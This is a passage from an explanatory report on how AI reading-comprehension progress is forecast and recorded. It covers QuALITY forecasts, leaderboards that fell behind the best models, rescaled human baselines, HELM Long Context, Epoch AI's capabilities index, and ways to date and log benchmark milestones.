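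QuALITY also has a second leaderboard, because it is one of the tasks in SCROLLS, a collection of long-text tests. NYU MLL notes that the best accuracy there in May 2023 was 48.1%. On QuALITY's own leaderboard, it was 62.3%. "The best score on QuALITY" therefore had at least two official values on the same day, and a forecasting question that didn't name the leaderboard could have resolved either way.

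### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Their estimates of the risk of human extinction drew most of the attention, but the 172 questions also included short-term ones about AI benchmarks.

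Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and each team wrote up its main arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The organizers wanted to find out whether these skills are early signs of a good long-range forecaster, because forecasts about 2050 can't be checked until then. Few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses for persuasion.

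The format required a lot of work. One participant wrote in the comments on the announcement that a single early forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. With so many questions to answer, some people may not have spent long on a reading benchmark.

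By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH, a set of competition math problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
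| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The organizers concluded that participants, and superforecasters in particular, had underestimated AI progress. The four results together support this conclusion well, but QuALITY is the weakest evidence for it. An event given a 20% chance should come true one time in five, and 43.5% is close to even odds. From QuALITY alone, it would be hard to say that the experts were wrong.

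The number of experts may also have been small. A post by the Institute and Rose Hadshar about the XPT's longer-range AI forecasts lists five domain experts on one question and nine on another, and around 30 superforecasters. If the QuALITY question drew a similar number of experts, replacing two or three of them could have changed the 43.5% figure a lot.

### Why one forecast was too high and the other too low

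According to a post on X by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the XPT question was about the state-of-the-art accuracy of models on QuALITY by June 2025. Metaculus instead asked for the SAT-style score on the hard half of the questions, with a deadline six months earlier.

| | Metaculus | XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance to change a forecast | End of 2024 | October 31, 2022 |
| Measure | SAT-style score, hard half | Accuracy |
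| Date of the result | January 1, 2025 | June 2025 |
| Settled at | 69.7 | The Institute's summary gives no score |
| Verdict | Forecast too high | Forecasts too low |

The different dates for the result probably matter least. The XPT announcement gives 2024 as the horizon for its short-run questions, while the later post gives June 2025. But the leaderboard has no entries after September 2024, and Anthropic had published its Claude 3 scores by March of that year.

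The dates of the forecasts matter much more. XPT participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The top-ranked system then had an accuracy of 62.3% and an SAT-style score of 39.6 on the hard half. Metaculus forecasters could keep updating for two more years and had seen GPT-4. Suppose a careful person predicted a hard-half score of 60 in October 2022 and had raised the forecast to 80 by late 2024. The actual score was 69.7, so the first forecast was too low and the second too high. Two studies could use these forecasts, report them accurately, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether people underestimate AI.

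The math benchmark gives some evidence that timing had a large effect. XPT superforecasters gave the MATH result a 9.3% chance. On Metaculus, where people could update their forecasts, a question about MATH from Barnett (2021) had a community prediction of 95%, and the result was 94.8%. Different people took part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but two more years of information is the most obvious explanation for such a large difference.

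The updated forecast for MATH was almost perfect, but the one for QuALITY was too high, most likely because the QuALITY leaderboard stopped getting entries that showed what the best models could do. Timing can't explain the difference. Metaculus forecasters who followed AI closely in 2024 were, if anything, at a disadvantage, because what they knew about the new models led them to raise their predictions while scores on the leaderboard didn't rise to match.

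The source of the XPT's final score could also have contributed. If the organizers counted published results such as Claude 3's 90.5%, participants had to foresee a 28-point rise in accuracy. If the organizers used the leaderboard's 83.1%, the rise was 21 points. Progress was fast on either figure, so the choice mainly affects the size of the underestimate. The Metaculus verdict is less secure, because it would probably not hold if Claude 3 Opus counted.

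### Did people beat a simple rule?

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably did a little better than the no-change forecast, though the evidence is weak, and there was no sign that it beat the trend forecast. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse than the participants.

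This is less embarrassing than it may sound. As the Institute points out, many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is very hard to beat on those. QuALITY was neither. Here is how the two rules would have done at predicting the leaderboard score of 69.7, with a ceiling of 100 for the trend:

| Forecast made in | No change | Logistic trend |
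|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 39.6 (30 too low) | 95 (25 too high) |
| June 2023 | 69.3 (almost exact) | 93 (24 too high) |

Both rules would have done badly in October 2022. Extending the trend from that date would have given a forecast 12 to 16 points above Claude 3 Opus's estimated score of 79 to 83, and "no change" would have been about 40 points too low. So extending the trend better predicted what models could do, but by June 2023 "no change" better predicted the leaderboard results. The Institute's finding is about averages over many questions, and it doesn't mean that either rule is reliable for a single benchmark.

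Still, the trend is a good place to start if the forecaster tries several ceilings and looks at the spread. A forecaster who starts from 83 to 93 for QuALITY needs a specific reason to forecast 70. In this case there was a good one, since by mid-2024 no leading developer had submitted anything for a year.

Waiting for developers to publish scores creates a different problem, because the scores can change after someone has used them. Epoch AI had to add a note to its review of forecasts for 2025 when the best result on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, went from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. Anyone writing a question that accepts published scores should therefore set a deadline for corrections.

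### The questions for 2030 and 2040

The other two questions are still open. For 2030, Metaculus shows a median of 97 from 11 forecasters, with the middle half between 93.1 and 98.9. For 2040, the latest known median is 99.1. An earlier Metaculus reading for 2040 showed a median of 98.2 from 22 forecasters, with the middle half between 92.8 and 99.5.

A score of 97 corresponds to an accuracy of almost 98% on the hard half, or about 24 mistakes in 1,044 questions. That accuracy may not be achievable, because readers in the human study rated only 98.5% of questions as clear and answerable. If the other 1.5% are mostly hard questions, they make up about 3% of the hard half, and even an excellent reader would get some of them wrong. People scored 85.4, so a model could read these texts considerably better than people did and still fall short of the median forecast.

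The leaderboard is a bigger problem because it was last updated in September 2024, and only its builders can grade answers to the secret test questions. If they have stopped grading, or if nobody submits a strong model, the best score will still be 69.7 in 2030. Researchers still use QuALITY itself. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on picking out the useful parts of a long document, tests its method on the hard questions, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), on storing documents in a model's parameters, uses the development questions. Neither result is on the leaderboard. No QuALITY scores are known for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though it would be surprising if they didn't beat Claude 3 Opus, which is now more than two and a half years old.

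The right forecast for 2030 therefore depends on both how well models read and whether a good score reaches the source that Metaculus uses. Suppose someone is certain that current models would score 95 but sees a 60% chance that the leaderboard never changes again. If Metaculus sticks to the leaderboard, that person's median should be the leaderboard's 69.7. The crowd doesn't seem to think this way. The lower edge of the middle half of its forecast is 93.1, so it gives at most a 25% chance to everything below that, including a frozen leaderboard. That looks much too low after what happened in 2025.

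The forecasters also don't seem to have reacted to the first result. The median for 2030 was 96.9 while the 2025 question was still open, and the page for Barnett's MATH question shows 96.9 again in November 2025 or later. There were only 11 forecasters, and some may not have looked at the question in years, so this could reflect neglect more than a considered opinion.

Metaculus could repair the questions by adding a fallback. If the leaderboard has had no update for a year, the best published score on the 1,065 hard development questions would count instead. Anyone can run that test, since the answers are public. But a model may have seen those answers in training, so the fallback should also require a closed-book test, in which the model answers without the text. If the closed-book score is far above the 38% that the builders' best system got on hard test questions without the text, part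 of the result may come from memory.

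## Keeping the record of progress

The QuALITY question resolved at a misleading score because its leaderboard had fallen behind the best models. Other records of AI progress have similar problems. One Stanford group publishes a yearly report, another has tested models on long texts, and Epoch AI runs a database of scores. None of these records tracks Marcus's milestone directly, so anyone following it has to combine several and know the weaknesses of each.

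### What 105% of human performance means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a chart that puts eleven benchmarks on one scale. Two of them are SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. For each year, the chart shows the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline:

charted value = 100 × best model's score / human score

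When a model's score is shown as a percentage of the human score, a lower human score can make the model look more impressive. People had an F1 of 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, according to its builders, so a model with an F1 of 94% would appear at 105%, and a perfect one at 112%. On NarrativeQA, where people scored about 57, a perfect model would reach 175%. On the Story Cloze Test, where people scored 100%, no model could get above 100%.

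Human scores depend partly on the test conditions. *LongBench v2* has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Stanford HAI reports that human experts got 53.7% right and the best model got 57.7%, or 107% of the human baseline. But the experts had a 15-minute limit. At 250 words a minute, a person would read 3,750 words in that time, less than half of the shortest text. The experts also had search tools, so they were looking things up more than reading. The low human score is partly deliberate, because the builders wanted questions that experts couldn't answer quickly.

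The 107% is also imprecise. The model got about 290 of the 503 questions right and the experts about 270, and each score is uncertain by about four points. If we correct for guessing among four options, the scores become 43.6 and 38.3, which puts the model at 114% of the experts' score.

Readers can easily mistake a rescaled score for a raw one. According to the report's text, performance on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, rose to "close to 100%" in 2025. The best raw score at the end of that year was 80.9%, so the higher figure is probably a percentage of the human baseline. A rise from 95% to 105% of that baseline also isn't necessarily as big an improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores are useful for ranking models and checking milestones, but very unreliable for judging the size of a gain.

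### Long windows and deep understanding

The AI Index also has a page on the gap between how much text models accept and how much they can use. Context windows have grown almost 30-fold a year since mid-2023. According to a 2025 analysis by Burnham and Adamczewski, the length at which leading models still got 80% right on Fiction.liveBench and MRCR grew about 250-fold over one nine-month period. At their yearly rate, context windows would have grown only about 13-fold in nine months. Usable length was therefore catching up quickly on these two tests, although Fiction.liveBench is tiny and MRCR measures retrieval.

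Stanford HAI still calls the gap wide and cites three other studies from 2025. In the LongBench v2 study, Bai and colleagues found that models did better when they reasoned step by step before answering. Yu and colleagues found that models were good at simple lookups but had trouble finding several matching items or applying a condition across a long document. In Ruth's novel, finding one letter from the grandmother would be a simple lookup, but finding every letter that arrived while the father was away would be much harder. Models could do such tasks if someone guided them through the items one at a time, but this was slow and expensive.

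Yang and colleagues tried to separate skill with long texts from what a model already knows. One model ranked seventh on raw scores but first on their measure. A model can therefore score high on a long-text test just because it is strong in general. All three studies date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

### HELM Long Context

Developers often test their own models on different versions of the same benchmark. In September 2025, Mai and Attia published HELM Long Context, which instead tests competing models on the same five tasks. They mention ten models in the text but list eleven in the results table. They used 100 examples per task and limited inputs to 128,000 "tokens", which they counted by splitting the text at spaces. This counts words, so the limit was closer to 170,000 tokens as models count them.

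| Task | What the model does | GPT-4.1 | Range across the eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | Answers from one short passage hidden among many | 88% | 56–88% |
| RULER HotPotQA | Combines several hidden passages | 70% | 35–70% |
| ∞Bench En.MC | Answers multiple-choice questions about a novel's plot | 97% | 72–97% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | Summarizes a novel | 17.4 | 11.0–17.6 |
| OpenAI-MRCR | Reproduces one of several similar texts from a long conversation | 21.4% | 9.9–25.6% |

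GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 58.8. That number is hard to interpret because the summary score, like NarrativeQA's, measures shared wording, so the average can't get close to 100.

The 97% on novels is far above the 21.4% on a copying task that a simple program could do perfectly, but it may reflect memory as well as reading, because the books are not new. ∞Bench's builders replaced the names of main characters so that models couldn't rely on memory, but this probably didn't disguise the books much. One sample question comes from a text that still mentions InGen, the company in *Jurassic Park*. A sample summary task uses *To the Lighthouse* with Mrs. Ramsay renamed Mrs. Bronwyn and Virginia Woolf's sentences otherwise unchanged. Mai and Attia report no closed-book scores, so their results don't show how much GPT-4.1 remembered.

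They also found that the models ranked in nearly the same order as on their leaderboard for general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This fits Yang and colleagues' warning that general ability accounts for much of a long-text score.

### Epoch AI's database and its combined index

Epoch AI's database is better for checking a single score. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced an overhaul of the site three months after its launch in November 2024. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with documented settings, and publishes the models' full answers for most of these. It collects other scores from outside sources and links to them. Its Fiction.liveBench scores come from that benchmark's own leaderboard, so any score missing there is also missing from the database.

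A model's score can depend a lot on who runs the test. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't tell which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic curve connects them:

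expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The calculation finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Scores from models that took both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

Suppose an easy reading test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 155, both with a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 would score 98% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model at 160 would score nearly 100% and 73%. The easy test hardly separates the two models, but the index can continue after individual benchmarks like this become saturated by relying on harder ones.

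For reading, the weakness is in the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, and only a few are close to reading:

- Fiction.liveBench
- LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the next word of a passage
- SuperGLUE
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions

The last three are older tests with scores from developers' reports, so a current model's index value probably depends very little on how well it reads. A higher value is good evidence that a model is stronger overall, but only indirect evidence that it can follow a novel.

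"Human level" on the index is also hard to define, because a single number can't show that people and many models have different strengths. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the opposite.

Anyone who copies an index value should write down the date, because Epoch AI recalculates old values when new results come in. The number of benchmarks grew from 41 in June 2026 to 59 by September. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a value of 149.9, while a table from Epoch AI gives 149.6. That change is small, but it could decide a forecasting question with a threshold of 149.8.

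### Two records that stopped

In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) built an open record of AI progress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. According to the launch announcement, the EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI raised legal, political and technical safety questions that it needed to start addressing. The record had three levels: problems, such as reading comprehension; metrics, such as F1 on SQuAD; and measurements, the scores of particular systems at particular times.

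Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric to specify the training data as well as the task. In 2017, their record listed bAbI, a set of very simple reading puzzles, as solved by systems trained on 10,000 examples per task, but not by systems trained on 1,000.

Nobody has updated the record since 2017, so it stops just before the parity claims of January 2018. It still describes the harder reading tests as generally unsolved, though a notice at the top now warns that it is out of date.

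Papers with Code, a wiki that linked research papers to their code and ranked systems on each benchmark, was much bigger. Coursera puts its size at 1,500 leaderboards covering more than 1,000 tasks. Meta, which owned the site, closed it around July 24–25, 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the leaderboards are gone and the address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Codesota wants to replace Papers with Code, so it has a reason to emphasize the loss. The old data remain public, but they don't cover results since July 2025.

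In June 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described an attempt to revive the site. AI agents read papers and fill in the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. This could solve the shortage of volunteers, but for now the record's accuracy depends on one person. Forecasters are safest if they save a dated copy of the page that will be used to judge their forecast.

### How scores mislead

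*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that many leaderboards were not updated regularly and could be missing new models. QuALITY's leaderboard is one example. Published papers don't fill this gap well. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that test language models in areas such as medicine and law, and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test.

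Some scores come only from the developer, and outsiders can't repeat the test. Google tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of the MRCR benchmark. Meta reported needle-in-a-haystack results for Llama 4 without saying which version of the test it had used. Mai and Attia therefore couldn't compare either company's results with other companies' scores.

A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same. ∞Bench's texts average about 200,000 tokens, but HELM Long Context leaves out the longest ones and samples 100 questions from the rest. GPT-4.1's 97% therefore doesn't belong on the same line of a chart as a score on all of ∞Bench's novels. The software that runs the test can also make a large difference. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with one testing program and 48.8 with another (cited in Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*).

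Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from SQuAD 2.0, DROP and another reading benchmark, HotpotQA, and found problems with up to 30% of the questions. Many had more correct answers than the answer key allowed. Others made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker had apparently made an answerable question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't".

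On these three benchmarks, bad questions caused between 77% and 91% of the models' apparent errors. After Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected them, OpenAI's o1 made only five mistakes on 557 questions. The original scores made early-2025 models look much less reliable on short passages than they were.

Developers tend to drop a benchmark when scores level off at around 90–95%, as happened with SQuAD. The record then ends before anyone learns whether models can get nearly everything right, which is what "reliably" requires. MMLU is a more recent case. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU scores, and warns that a missing score isn't evidence of a bad one. A record-keeper can partly make up for this by running several models on both the old test and its replacement,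 so that the two sets of scores overlap.

It isn't always obvious when a test is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty of that gap. If the result is *R*, their index is e^(−*R*²), and they count 0.7 or above as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

But the MRCR scores in HELM Long Context show a problem with the index. The best score was 25.6% and the fifth-best was 20.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 19 points, because it deliberately counts 100 questions as only 10. *R* is therefore about 0.25 and the index is 0.94, or "very high" saturation, on a test where every model did badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation. Models may therefore have been stuck at low scores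 on some of the 29 benchmarks, so a record should always include the scores as well as the index.

### Which date counts

A milestone can have at least four dates: when the developer first reaches it privately, when the developer announces it, when people can use the model, and when someone outside the company publishes a test of it. These dates can be months apart. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of December 20, 2024, and a release date of April 16, 2025. The answer to a question about what AI could do by the end of 2024 might therefore depend on which date the question's writer meant.

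A forecasting question can resolve differently depending on whether a milestone is dated by the model's release or by the publication of its result. Suppose the milestone is 95% on the ∞Bench plot questions about novels, as HELM Long Context uses them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and Mai and Attia published its 97% score on September 29, 168 days later. They tested the April 14 version, so the model already had the ability at release. "Will a model reach 95% before July 1, 2025?" would resolve Yes if the release date counts and No if the result has to be published by then.

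For charts of progress, the best date to use is the release date of the exact version that passed. It should be marked "no later than", because an earlier, untested model might also have passed. For settling a forecast, the date the evidence was published is usually better, since a judge can't use a result that nobody has seen. The record should also include private results and announcements, labeled as the company's claims until someone else can check them.

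### A log entry

Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format for test results and a public database that uses it. They record whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and they keep conflicting scores side by side. A person following a single milestone can use a simpler version with a column for forecasts:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability, the threshold and the score | At least 95% on multiple-choice questions about novels' plots. Score: 97 out of 100. |
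| Model and dates | Exact version, release date, date of the result | GPT-4.1, version of April 14, 2025, released that day. Result published September 29, 2025. |
| Test version | Benchmark, subset and any changes | ∞Bench En.MC as used in HELM Long Context: 100 questions, texts of up to 128,000 words, main characters renamed |
| Conditions | What the model received and how it had to answer | The novel's text and one question. The model replied with a single letter. |
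| Human baseline | Score, number of people, time limit, access to the text | None reported |
| Source | Who ran the test, and where a copy of the result is | Mai and Attia, independent of OpenAI. Copy of the results page saved with the entry. |
| Forecasts then standing | Question, probability and the date someone read it | None known for this test. For reading a novel before 2030: Manifold 96% (April 2025), Metaculus 99.8% (October 2025). |
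| Doubts | Anything that could change the verdict | Well-known novels and no closed-book test. The 95% interval is about 91% to 99%, so the true rate may be below the threshold. |

This entry supports a claim about GPT-4.1 and one set of questions, but it doesn't settle Marcus's milestone.

Nobody should edit an entry once it is recorded. Batzner and colleagues don't allow changes to accepted records and handle mistakes through separate corrections. If someone later found that GPT-4.1 could answer 60 of the 100 questions without the books, for example, that result would go below the original entry with its own date and source. Readers could then see what the evidence was in September 2025 and why the verdict changed.
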